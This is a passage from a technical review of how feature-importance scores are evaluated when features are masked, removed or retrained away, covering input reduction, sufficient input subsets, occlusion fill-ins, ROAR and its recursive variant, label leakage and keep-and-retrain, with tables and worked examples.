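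Zhou and colleagues measure correlation with the outcome held fixed, which can make unrelated features look related. For a given outcome, a higher value of A requires a lower value of C or of the noise. In this example, A and C are independent, but their correlation is −0.63 once the outcome is fixed. Removing C before scoring A does not change A's score here because their effects add, but it could if they interacted.

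The evidence that the corrected scores are better is mostly domain knowledge. In data on 579 liver patients, for example, the correction raised the scores for total protein and the enzyme alkaline phosphatase from near zero. Zhou and colleagues defend this by describing how doctors use the two tests. That makes the new scores plausible, but it doesn't show how much either test adds to predictions for these patients.

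Sengupta and colleagues tested this more directly by adding near-copies of the strongest feature to simulated household electricity data and checking whether the four original features kept their order. With 5 to 20 copies, MCIR reversed the order of about 1.4 of the six feature pairs on average. Ordinary mutual information, which looks at each feature separately, reversed none with 5 copies and about four with 10 or more. This supports conditioning less than it appears to, because extra copies can't change the mutual information between an original feature and a fixed output. The reversals under ordinary mutual information must therefore have come from changes in the model's output or from estimation error.

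### Whether the view makes reliability trivial

If every score holds only for its own set of features, removing one creates a new set to which the old scores don't apply, but it can't make those scores wrong. This doesn't help an analyst who trusted an old score of zero and discarded a backup feature. The view also leaves users without an obvious default set in which to score a feature. With 20 features, each one has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible sets of companions.

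The reply to the first complaint is that naming the set of features present makes a claim testable. In the backup model, max(3x₁, 2x₂) + c·x₃, someone who says only that x₂ is unimportant can answer any counterexample by saying they had other conditions in mind. But if they say that x₂ adds nothing when x₁ is masked, two runs of the model show that they are wrong. The second rule of König and colleagues provides another check. Adding the dominant feature to G can change the score of j only if the two are dependent given the rest of G, so any apparent change without that dependence is estimation error.

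This reply works, but the problem of reliability remains, because a label doesn't show whether a score measured with one set of features will hold for another.

The decision at hand usually determines which set of features to use. A bank explaining a past refusal needs all the features on the completed form, while an operator with a failed sensor needs only the inputs that still work. Testability doesn't settle the choice, because every set gives a testable claim. When nobody knows which feature will go missing, reporting each score twice, once with all features present and once without the top feature, would cover the most consequential loss and require one more round of scoring.

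### Who chooses the set, and what a larger set costs

Choosing which features to measure importance against is sometimes a non-technical decision. A lending model that never receives an applicant's sex may still use it indirectly through correlated features, some of which may be legitimate grounds for a decision. König and colleagues suggest scoring each input twice, first relative to the legitimate variable and then relative to both that variable and the protected one. Any fall from the first score to the second is indirect influence that the legitimate variable doesn't account for. In their simulation, the score fell for only one of the two main inputs. To use this method, someone must first decide which variables are legitimate, and that can't be determined statistically.

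The choice can also be abused. A lender could make a postcode look harmless by conditioning on a near-copy of it, just as conditioning on X₁ cut the information in X₂ from 0.49 bits to 0.02. This would be harder if the lender had to choose the set before seeing any scores and publish results for more than one set.

MCIR uses an algorithm to choose the neighbourhood. The algorithm lists the features most strongly related to the one being scored and tries neighbourhoods of increasing size. It then picks the single size, used for all features, that gives the lowest weighted sum of three quantities: how much the ranking varies when the data are resampled, how much dependence remains outside the neighbourhood, and the size itself. Sengupta and colleagues tried 48 combinations of sample size and weights on the electricity data, and the algorithm chose one neighbour every time. Larger neighbourhoods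 left less dependence outside them but made the rankings less stable.

That instability arises because conditioning on k yes-or-no features divides the data into as many as 2ᵏ groups. Ten such features allow 1,024 groups, so 1,000 rows would average less than one row per group. Estimators for continuous features avoid such groups by assuming a shape for the distribution or by using nearby rows, but either approach can introduce errors. Conditioning on too few features causes a different error, because information shared with an omitted feature then counts as unique.

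The estimation method can matter as much as the set of features. Sengupta and colleagues computed MCIR scores with two estimators on the same data, model outputs and neighbourhoods. The rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.58, and the two top-ten lists shared about six features. Relative feature importance has a similar weakness, because the analyst has to estimate the distribution that the replacement values are drawn from. König and colleagues' significance tests treat both that estimate and the model as fixed, so their confidence intervals leave out error in the estimated distribution.

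## Evidence from masking inputs while the model stays fixed

All three views include claims about scores on inputs that lack the dominant feature. The way to get such scores with the least compute is to mask the feature, leave the model unchanged and score the remaining features again. The new scores may show which evidence the model uses when its main evidence is missing, or only how the model responds to an off-distribution input. The interaction identity doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it defines any change in a feature's effect as an interaction, whatever caused it.

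### Removing the least important words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied this problem in language tasks with a procedure called **input reduction**:

1. Score each word by how much the model's confidence in its original prediction falls without that word.
2. Remove the word with the lowest score.
3. Score the remaining words again and repeat, stopping before the prediction changes.

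To save time, they estimated the scores from gradients, which selected the same words for removal as exact scores did. They also considered up to five low-scoring words at each step to find the shortest possible inputs.

Input reduction removes the words ranked least important, so it tests whether a ranking stays stable after small removals that should hardly matter. It doesn't directly test what happens when a dominant word is removed.

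Feng and colleagues used three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out words from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or image unchanged.

| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, shortened text | Average words left after fine-tuning |
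|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 81% | 32% | 4.97 |
| SNLI (human accuracy for "follows" only) | 1.50 | 76% | 28% | 2.20 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76% | 41% | 2.87 |

The models gave the same answers on the shortened texts as on the originals, often with similar confidence. One SQuAD question asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on. The model still gave the right answer when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People shown the shortened texts alongside randomly shortened ones had little preference between them.

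The importance scores also changed as words were removed. One question was originally "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the first removal, "advertisement" was the most important word and "QuickBooks" the least. Once "QuickBooks" was removed, "advertisement" became the least important word and was removed next.

If the score of "advertisement" fell to about zero, the damage formula implies that removing both words does almost no damage, although removing "advertisement" alone does a lot. The two words then interact strongly, even though one of them had the lowest score in the sentence. This may be because, without "advertisement", the name "QuickBooks" draws the model towards the wrong company.

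Feng and colleagues call this **second-order sensitivity**, meaning how much the importance scores change when the input changes slightly. First-order sensitivity is how much the prediction changes, which in calculus is the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ. Second-order sensitivity corresponds to the rate at which that slope changes with another feature, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. When whole words are removed, the pairwise interaction plays the role of this second derivative. A word can have almost no effect on the output but a large effect on another word's score, so a stable prediction doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The example shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

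### Weak evidence or a strange input

Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence. The models were not trained to give low confidence on fragments, so their confidence stayed high even when the remaining words had lost the original meaning. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" had the lowest importance score and was removed first. This made the question unanswerable, because the paragraph described two teams, but the model gave the same answer. The low score was correct because the model's answer did not depend on the team's name.

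To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the models to give uncertain predictions on the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal SQuAD questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%, but the shortened questions ended up more than twice as long. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. Models with almost the same accuracy on normal text therefore kept different words under masking, which suggests that part of the original result came from the models reacting to strange inputs.

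However, when Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three labels. A quirk of one network would be unlikely to carry over so well. SNLI's second sentences are known to contain accidental clues to the label, so a fragment that means nothing to a person may still be weak evidence in that dataset.

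More recent language models can also produce the same output after much of the input is removed. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) applied greedy pruning to natural prompts averaging 39 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed 61% of the tokens without changing the model's continuation. Most of the prompts lost tokens near the end as well as the beginning. Shuffling the remaining tokens reduced the match with the original continuation almost to zero, so their effect depended heavily on their order.

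*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples, removing 65% of the characters on average while preserving the content of the output. It attributes most of the variation to model size. The average reduction was 86% and 79% for two models with about 70 billion parameters, and 52% for one with 8 billion. But it was only 44% for a model with 24 billion, so size can't be the whole explanation.

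These newer results repeat the 2018 finding that a model can lose most of its input and give the same output. They don't test the related finding about the scores of the remaining words, because the amount of removable text doesn't show whether those scores changed. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) offers a less troubling explanation for the large cuts, that prompts are often redundant and many different ones lead to nearly the same output.

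### Masking the top evidence and looking again

A more direct test masks the strongest evidence and checks whether the rest can support the same decision. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, do this with **sufficient input subsets**. Each is a small group of features that keeps the output at or above a threshold τ when everything else is masked. The model never changes. The procedure has four steps:

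1. Mask whichever feature lowers the output least, and continue until every feature is masked.
2. Restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored features are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the remaining features.
4. Stop when the remaining features together no longer reach τ.

This procedure finds the dormant feature in the backup model, max(3x₁, 2x₂) + 0.5x₃. With τ = 2, the first subset is x₁ alone. The remaining features still give 2.5, so the search continues and finds x₂ alone, then stops because x₃ gives only 0.5. In the joint model, 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃, the search stops after x₁ because x₂ adds nothing without x₁. The result depends on the threshold. With τ = 3, the search would also stop after x₁ in the backup model and miss x₂.

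The first step has to continue until no features are left, because the output doesn't always fall steadily. For one handwritten 9, the model's confidence dropped below the threshold of 0.7 and then recovered as more pixels were masked. Stopping at the first drop would have produced a needlessly large subset.

Carter and colleagues compared their subsets with features chosen by integrated gradients, LIME and one-at-a-time masking. When the other methods were limited to the same number of features, their choices often failed to reach the threshold. This is partly because only the new method searched for small sets that reach it.

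A test on DNA is more independent because it compared the chosen letters with binding patterns that biologists already knew. Carter and colleagues trained 422 networks, each to predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The sufficient subsets matched the known patterns better than the other methods' choices did. But most sequences had only one subset, so this result mainly validates the first round. The second and third subsets found in some beer reviews show that the model could reach its decision in several ways, but there was no comparable check on whether those ways made sense.

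Each subset is also tested on an input that is almost entirely masked. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that classifiers of small photographs made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, even though people could recognise nothing in the remaining pixels. But it argues that these pixels contain valid statistical patterns, because such patterns alone are enough for high accuracy on test images. An input that looks meaningless to people is therefore not proof of an artefact, although a pattern that is real in the dataset may still fail elsewhere.

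### How many rounds stay meaningful

Two related methods also mask the top evidence and look for more, though they retrain the model in every round. They show how far masking can go before the evidence runs out, but not what the original model would have used.

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, wanted to outline objects in photographs using only labels such as "dog" for the whole image. A classifier tends to concentrate on one distinctive part, such as the head. Their method, **adversarial erasing**, has four steps:

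1. Train a classifier on the images.
2. Use class activation mapping (CAM), which produces a heat map of the regions that support a label, to find the strongest region.
3. Replace that region with the average pixel value of the training images.
4. Retrain on the erased images and repeat, then merge the erased regions into an outline of the object.

The table shows how well a segmentation network performed when trained on regions from one to four rounds. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, as a percentage of the area that either one covers.

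| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all classes | 44.9 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Cars | 29.2 | 44.2 | 54.5 | 59.0 |
| Cats | 60.0 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 57.2 |
| Chairs | 13.6 | 13.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Classifier's final training loss (approximate) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

On average, the fourth round made results worse. Wei and colleagues explain that so little of the object was left in some images that the classifier relied on the background. They therefore kept only the first three rounds. But the best stopping point differed between classes. Results for chairs got worse after the first round and those for cats after the second, while those for cars were still improving in the fourth. A single cut-off would keep misleading regions for some classes and discard useful ones for others.

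*Cascading Class Activation Mapping* (Choi, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a gentler form of masking. Its method, **CasCAM**, trains a classifier, makes a heat map M with values from 0 to 1, and multiplies each pixel by e^(−θM). It then rescales the image, trains a new classifier and repeats. The final map is a weighted average of the maps from all rounds, with more weight on the early ones. At the paper's usual setting of θ = 0.3, each round dims the dominant feature without removing it, since even the strongest pixel keeps about 74% of its brightness before rescaling.

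Choi and colleagues tested CasCAM on photographs of pets to which they had added the word "Cat" or "Dog". The highest point of CasCAM's map fell on the animal in 89.24% of images, compared with 42.29% for GradCAM, a standard method that makes one map from one model. This shows that the later classifiers could learn from the animal. The first classifier may well have relied on the added word, though, so the result doesn't show that CasCAM explains that classifier better. If the first classifier did rely on the word, GradCAM would be right to highlight it, but the test would count that as a miss.

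Choi and colleagues don't say after how many rounds the newly found regions stop being meaningful. They warn that too many rounds leave noise and spurious patterns, but their accuracy rose by 24.2 percentage points between 3 and 10 rounds. That test can't show when the regions stop being evidence of what the classifier used, because any map that peaks on the animal scores well, even if the classifier was using something else.

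Of the three methods, only sufficient input subsets has a stopping rule based on the original model's output. The rule identifies when the remaining features no longer support the decision, but only if the model's output on a heavily masked input can be trusted.

### How the fill-in changes the answer

A masked feature has to be replaced with something, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Carter and colleagues found that average values and values from other inputs had similar effects on predictions, whereas zeros had a larger effect. The differences can be much greater in images.

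Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared 40 ways of running a deletion test on the same 100 photographs. They varied the number of patches, the classifier and the fill-in, which could be:

- the average colour of the dataset
- patches from another training image
- a colour sampled from the same image
- a simple repair based on neighbouring pixels
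- new content from a diffusion model, which generates realistic images

They used each set-up to rank the same attribution methods by faithfulness. Masking the strongest patches first produced 17 different rankings, and masking the weakest first produced 23. Someone promoting a particular method could choose a set-up in which it did well.

The **R-OMS score** (reference-out-of-model-scope) measures the damage from masking. The analyst masks random patches, records the probability that the model still assigns to the class it chose for the complete image, and averages this over different amounts of masking. A high score means that the model can still use what is left, while a low score means that masking almost anything destroys the prediction.

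This number accounts for much of the conflict between the two directions. It equals the average of a deletion curve when patches are masked in random order. Suppose it is 0.2 on an output scale from 0 to 1. Masking the strongest patches first can then lower the average by at most 0.2, even with a perfect ranking, while masking the weakest first can raise it by up to 0.8. A strongest-first test can therefore barely distinguish good rankings from bad ones when the fill-in is harsh, and a weakest-first test has the same problem when the fill-in is mild.

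Blücher and colleagues subtract the strongest-first average from the weakest-first average, which cancels out the random baseline. This reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Agreement between set-ups helps in choosing a method, but it isn't evidence that any method scores the weaker features correctly after the dominant ones are removed.

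Whether an input is strange also depends on the model. Blücher and colleagues tested two versions of the ResNet50 image classifier that differed only in their training. When they covered patches with the average colour, one version's confidence fell quickly, while the other, trained on heavily altered images, had learned to ignore blank patches and often kept its prediction. Patches from other training images look natural on their own, but they caused a steep drop in confidence because they conflicted with the rest of the picture.

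The diffusion fill-in had the highest R-OMS scores, but this doesn't make it the best choice for every purpose. If an analyst masks a dog's head and the diffusion model paints in another head, the prediction stays the same because the dominant feature is back. A high R-OMS score can't show whether this happened or whether the tested model predicts well without the head. The shape of a mask can also leak information, since a blank area shaped like a dog still suggests a dog.

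### Why normal behaviour doesn't settle the masked scores

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) gives a mathematical reason for the problem. It derives limits on how far two models can differ on masked inputs if they give similar outputs on complete ones. When the masked features are filled in with values that are realistic given the visible features, the difference can't exceed the largest difference between the models on realistic inputs. When the fill-in is a fixed value or ignores the visible features, the limit depends on how much the models differ on all possible inputs, including those that never occur.

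A small example shows what this means for a ranking. Suppose that x₁ is never below 1 in real data, and take these two models:

- A = 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃
- B = 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 2·max(0, 1 − x₁)·x₃

Models A and B give identical outputs on every real input, so no test on real data could tell them apart. With all inputs at 1 and masked values set to 0, both also rank the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ by leave-one-out score. After x₁ is masked, x₂ scores 1 and x₃ scores 0.5 in model A, so their order is unchanged. In model B, x₃ scores 2.5 and moves ahead of x₂. If the analyst sets x₁ to 1.5 instead of 0, the extra term disappears and the two models agree.

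Realistic fill-ins also have a drawback, because they raise the limit on how quickly predictions can change with the input. Suppose a model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in its input and never exceeds B in size. Lin and colleagues show that, with a fixed fill-in, predictions on masked inputs also change by at most L per unit. With a realistic fill-in, the limit is L + 2BM, where M measures how quickly the plausible replacement values change with the visible features. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.8, their formula gives M ≈ 1.05. If L and B are both 1, the limit rises from 1 to about 3.1. These limits are worst cases, and they assume the analyst knows the distribution of replacement values exactly.

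Training the model on masked inputs, or retraining it without the feature, would make masked inputs more like its training data, but the scores would then describe a different model.

### When masking changes the remaining features

Masking can also change how a model reads the features that are still visible. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, found this in DNABERT-2, a language model for DNA. DNABERT-2 groups DNA letters into tokens of varying length, and replacing one letter with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, can break up the group around it. They masked letters in random sequences of 512 and counted the tokens:

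| Letters masked | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens | 111.5 | 142.3 | 186.2 | 253.1 | 445.9 |

After 300 letters are masked, DNABERT-2 receives four times as many tokens as before, and many of the unmasked letters belong to different tokens. Their scores may then change because of the new grouping rather than the missing evidence. HyenaDNA treats every letter as a token and stays at 513 tokens throughout, so deletion curves for the two models don't measure the same thing. Han and Kim cite a study that avoided this mismatch by masking whole tokens in DNABERT-2 and single letters in the other model, while keeping the number of masked letters equal.

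They also found a case in which masking created evidence. Their models predicted whether particular proteins bind to a DNA sequence. For the protein CTCF, the average output was 0.676 at the start of the deletion curve. It fell to 0.555 after 32 letters were masked, rose to 0.767 after 128, and ended at 0.596 when every letter was masked, still above the decision boundary. At the first step, masking letters in random order lowered the output to 0.401, a larger drop than masking the supposedly important letters caused.

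The choice of fill-in mattered even more for another protein, TBP. The model's average output for real binding sequences was 0.745. Replacing every letter with N lowered it to 0.187, while using random letters instead raised it to 0.983. Although both replacements removed all the original evidence, the model scored the first as a clear negative and the second as a near-certain positive.

### Checks for artefacts

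The quickest check is to run the model on a fully masked input, as Han and Kim recommend. For the protein MAX the output was 0.032, which is low enough for a deletion curve to fall. For CTCF it was 0.596, so the analyst should not trust scores from heavily masked inputs until they find a better replacement for the masked letters. The analyst should also count the model's tokens before and after masking. If the count changes, masking whole tokens is safer than masking letters.

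A second fill-in helps if it is likely to cause different errors from the first. For example, a diffusion model may redraw a missing head, which a constant colour can't do, but it is less likely than a constant colour to confuse the classifier. If a feature rises to the top with both fill-ins, its rise is unlikely to be a reaction to just one of them. If it rises with only one, the description of the result should state which fill-in was used and which features were present.

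Masking any feature is likely to change the scores somewhat, so as a control the analyst should also mask the same number of randomly chosen features, rescore the rest, and repeat this several times. If the scores shift about as much as they did after the dominant feature was masked, the shift isn't specific to that feature. The control matters because, in the "advertisement" example, removing just the lowest-scoring word substantially reordered the words that remained.

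Later rounds of masking also need a check against chance, because a method that must always pick a next-best region will sometimes pick a meaningful one by luck. For a known pattern of L letters in a sequence of N, Han and Kim calculate that a randomly placed region of the same length overlaps the pattern by an average of L/(N − L + 1). That is 3.8% for CTCF's 19-letter pattern in a sequence of 512 letters. The scores for TBP recovered 1.3% of its pattern, which is no better than chance.

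The analyst can sometimes avoid fill-ins by finding real inputs that lack the dominant feature, such as photographs in which the dog's head is out of frame. If the features that gained importance under masking also matter most in those photographs, the model probably uses them as secondary evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the photographs may differ in other ways, such as showing more of the background.

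## Evidence from removing features and retraining

Retraining a model without the top features avoids the main objection to masking, which is that the model is tested on inputs unlike its training data. The retrained model can also learn to use information that the old model ignored. Checking whether it ranks the remaining features as the old scores did is therefore a demanding test of the original ranking. Few experiments make that comparison directly. Most measure only the new model's accuracy, which depends on how much useful information is left, not on how the new model would score each remaining feature.

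### Remove and retrain

The best-known test of this kind is **ROAR** (remove and retrain), from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It evaluates methods that score the pixels of an image:

1. Train a classifier, then score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
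3. Train new classifiers from scratch on each copy, five times over, and measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels and compare the results.

If a ranking is good, removing its top-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels. ROAR computes the scores once and uses that ranking to choose which pixels to remove at each level, even though it retrains the model each time.

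As a baseline, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. This reduced the classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained model reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than from lost information.

On three image datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by three common methods lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. These methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients). SmoothGrad-Squared (SmoothGradSQ) and VarGrad combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, with VarGrad taking their variance. Removing the pixels these two methods ranked highest lowered accuracy far more than random removal did.

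When accuracy barely falls, the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. If other pixels duplicate the information, the old score can be correct about the old model, but ROAR would still count the result against the score. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop when the last duplicate is removed. That works only if the duplicates rank high enough to be removed before almost everything else is gone.

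### Recomputing the scores in each round

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, addressed this problem with **Recursive ROAR**, which they applied to text:

1. Train a model and score every token in every text.
2. Mask the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, mask the next 10%, and repeat until every token is masked.

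They illustrate the difference with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model that relies on "great" may give "liked" a low score. ROAR would then mask "great" and then "movie", and a retrained model could still recognise a positive review from "liked". In the recursive version, the model retrained without "great" has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method now ranks that word first. Recursive feature elimination works in the opposite order, removing the weakest features first.

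Madsen and colleagues checked the procedure on an artificial dataset from the original ROAR study. Each example has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is above zero. Only four of the 16 features have nonzero signal weights a. All 16 share the noise η, with weights d, and ε is separate noise. Madsen and colleagues ranked the features by the weights of a linear model. Ranking them once gave a worse removal order than the true one, but re-ranking after each removal gave exactly the same results as the true order.

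They describe the four informative features as mutually redundant. The formula gives a further reason for the first ranking to fail, which is that the other 12 features help the model subtract the shared noise. The least-squares weights are proportional to

a − d × (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01)

where a·d is the sum of the products of matching entries and |d|² is the sum of the squares of d. Suppose that every entry of d is 1 and that the four signal weights are 2, 1, 1 and 0.1.

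| | First three features | Fourth feature | Each of the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with all 16 present | 1.74, 0.74, 0.74 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Weight after retraining without the first three | – | 0.09 | −0.01 |

The fourth feature initially has the smallest weight of all 16. After the first three are removed and the model is retrained, it has 12 times the weight of any other remaining feature. The 12 uninformative features mattered only because they removed noise from the stronger signals, so they lose most of their importance when those signals are removed.

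The main experiments used eight datasets and two models. The datasets were two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDB), two sets of hospital records (Diabetes and Anemia), the SNLI sentence pairs and three sets of artificial questions (bAbI-1 to bAbI-3). One model was an LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, with an attention layer. The other was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Madsen and colleagues summarise each curve with a score called **RACU**:

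RACU = (area between the random-masking curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random-masking curve and the performance with everything masked)

A method that immediately destroyed all performance would score 100%, and one no better than random masking would score 0%. These are some of the results.

| Dataset | Scoring method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Gradient | 57.4 | 57.9 |
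| Diabetes | Integrated gradients | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | Gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| SST | Integrated gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 | Gradient | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| bAbI-3 | Integrated gradients | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No method was best throughout, and the same method could rank features well for one model and worse than random for the other. An analyst who switches models therefore can't assume the same method will still work well.

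Comparing the two versions of ROAR is the most direct test of the original ranking. If that ranking stayed correct as tokens were removed, both versions would mask nearly the same tokens and produce nearly the same curves. On the Diabetes dataset the curves differed, and for both models gradient scores appeared faithful only in the recursive version. The records average more than 2,000 tokens and contain many redundancies, so the first set of scores missed substitute tokens that the later models used.

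The difference was larger when fewer tokens were masked at each step. With RoBERTa and integrated gradients, masking about 51 tokens of each Diabetes record in one step reduced performance from 76% to 65%. Masking 10 tokens one at a time, with a new model and new scores after each, reduced it to 55%. On bAbI-3 with gradient scores, masking about 30 tokens in one step reduced performance from 81% to 65%, and masking 10 tokens one at a time reduced it to 30%. After the top token was masked, the tokens ranked just below it in the first ranking were evidently not the most important ones left.

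But recomputing the scores did not make the lower ones accurate. Madsen and colleagues found that performance usually dropped most when they removed the first 10% or 20% of tokens. They conclude that the scores are best at ranking the most important tokens and become noisy below that. An outdated ranking can't explain the noise, because they recomputed the scores from a new model in each round. Some curves may also flatten because little performance is left to lose, so the 20% mark is a rough guide, not a threshold for other data.

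### Masks that reveal the label

Removing features can add information about the label if the label affects which features are removed. Madsen and colleagues score each word's importance to the text's correct label, so positive and negative reviews can lose different words.

They use the word "and" as an example. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and "and" appears in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Guessing "positive" whenever the word appears and "negative" otherwise is right 60% of the time. Now suppose the scoring method finds "and" important only for positive reviews, so the evaluator masks it only there. Any review with a mask must then be positive, and any review that still contains "and" must be negative. Guessing "negative" for the rest raises accuracy to 80%, although the evaluator has only removed words.

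This **label leakage** raises the retrained model's accuracy, which makes a scoring method look worse than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that it can't make a method look better in their test. They saw signs of it on bAbI-3, where RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when they masked 60% of the tokens. Recursion can reduce leakage, because the next model will rely on the telltale "and", which a faithful method will then remove. Leakage may also explain part of the advantage of small steps, since masking 51 tokens at once could reveal more about the label than masking 10.

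In images, the outline of the removed area can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leak strongly affects the results of pixel-removal tests. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces the missing pixels with noisy estimates that make the mask hard to detect. It also skips retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that when the removed pixels are filled with a fixed colour, a retrained model can learn to predict the class from the mask, so its accuracy no longer measures how much information the image has lost.

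When an analyst drops the same column from every row, the column's absence reveals nothing about any particular row. Qian and colleagues, for example, removed eGFR from their kidney data for all patients. Retraining is therefore easier to interpret for tables than for text or images in which each input loses different features.

### The sign problem

Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves these features until last, even if the model relies on them heavily. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why respected methods scored below random in ROAR.

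A group of features is called **secondary evidence** for a class if it is informative about that class but more informative about another. Suppose ten digits are equally common, and a vertical stroke appears in 90% of ones, 60% of sevens and no other digit. The stroke is strong evidence for a one, so ROAR removes it from the ones. In a seven, the stroke may get a negative score because it is evidence for a one, and ROAR then leaves it in place. The stroke now appears only in sevens, so the chance that a digit with the stroke is a seven rises from 40% to 100%. The information that the stroke gives about whether a digit is a seven rises from 0.09 to 0.23 bits.

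Cai and colleagues prove that secondary evidence becomes more informative in this way, assuming that the removal erases it from the other class but not from this one. Their proof uses an approximation in its last step, but the result holds exactly if the feature was already more common inside the class than outside it, because a feature that stays as common inside the class becomes a better clue as it disappears elsewhere. As in label leakage, the cause is that the evaluator removes the feature from some classes and not others. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that dropping a stronger column from a table makes a weaker one more informative about the label.

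Even a feature that supports the correct class can get a negative importance score, because it may support another class more. Classifiers usually turn raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the probability of each class depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose that the rest of an image gives "seven" a raw score of 2 and "one" a raw score of 1, and that the other classes have negligible probability. The probability of a seven is then 73%. If a stroke adds 1 to the raw score for "seven" and 2 to the raw score for "one", both reach 3 and the probability of a seven falls to 50%, so the stroke gets a negative importance score.

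Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores fixes this part of the problem, but it doesn't help with redundant features, which can have scores near zero and still let a retrained model recover the lost accuracy.

### Keeping the strongest features

Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test. In **keep and retrain**, the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring features, removes the rest and trains a new model, so higher accuracy indicates better importance scores. The table shows the accuracy of retrained models with 90% of the pixels removed. Keeping the lowest-scoring 10% is the same as removing the highest-scoring 90%, as ROAR does at that level.

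| Pixels kept | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | STL-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Lowest 10% by gradient | 88.9% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| Highest 10% by gradient | 94.4% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Lowest 10% by integrated gradients | 97.0% | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| Highest 10% by integrated gradients | 99.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% |

On the digits, a model trained on the pixels that integrated gradients ranked last was 97% accurate. On both sets of photographs, the bottom tenth of the plain-gradient ranking was slightly more useful than the top tenth. A low position in a signed ranking is therefore not evidence that a feature will be useless to a new model.

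Hooker and colleagues found that keep-and-retrain barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores, which made remove-and-retrain (ROAR) look better at separating methods than it was. In Cai and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients ranked first on all three datasets, as they had expected from theory.

That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because label leakage now makes the method look better. If the pattern of kept pixels reveals the class, accuracy rises. On the digits, keeping the right 10% of pixels gave almost the same accuracy as keeping the complete images, and an outline of the digit might be enough for that. The test also can't show whether the method ranks the weaker features correctly, because it removes them.

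A variant comes closer to testing the weaker features on the original model. Cai and colleagues removed the pixels with the largest absolute scores and then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a class. With 90% of the pixels removed from the digits, accuracy was 11% when the pixels were chosen by integrated gradients and 33% when they were chosen at random. The unchanged earlier layers could extract almost nothing from the pixels with the smallest scores, so those small scores were correct. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 20% with either method, so the test couldn't establish whether the low scores were correct.

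### A blurred ranking can do better

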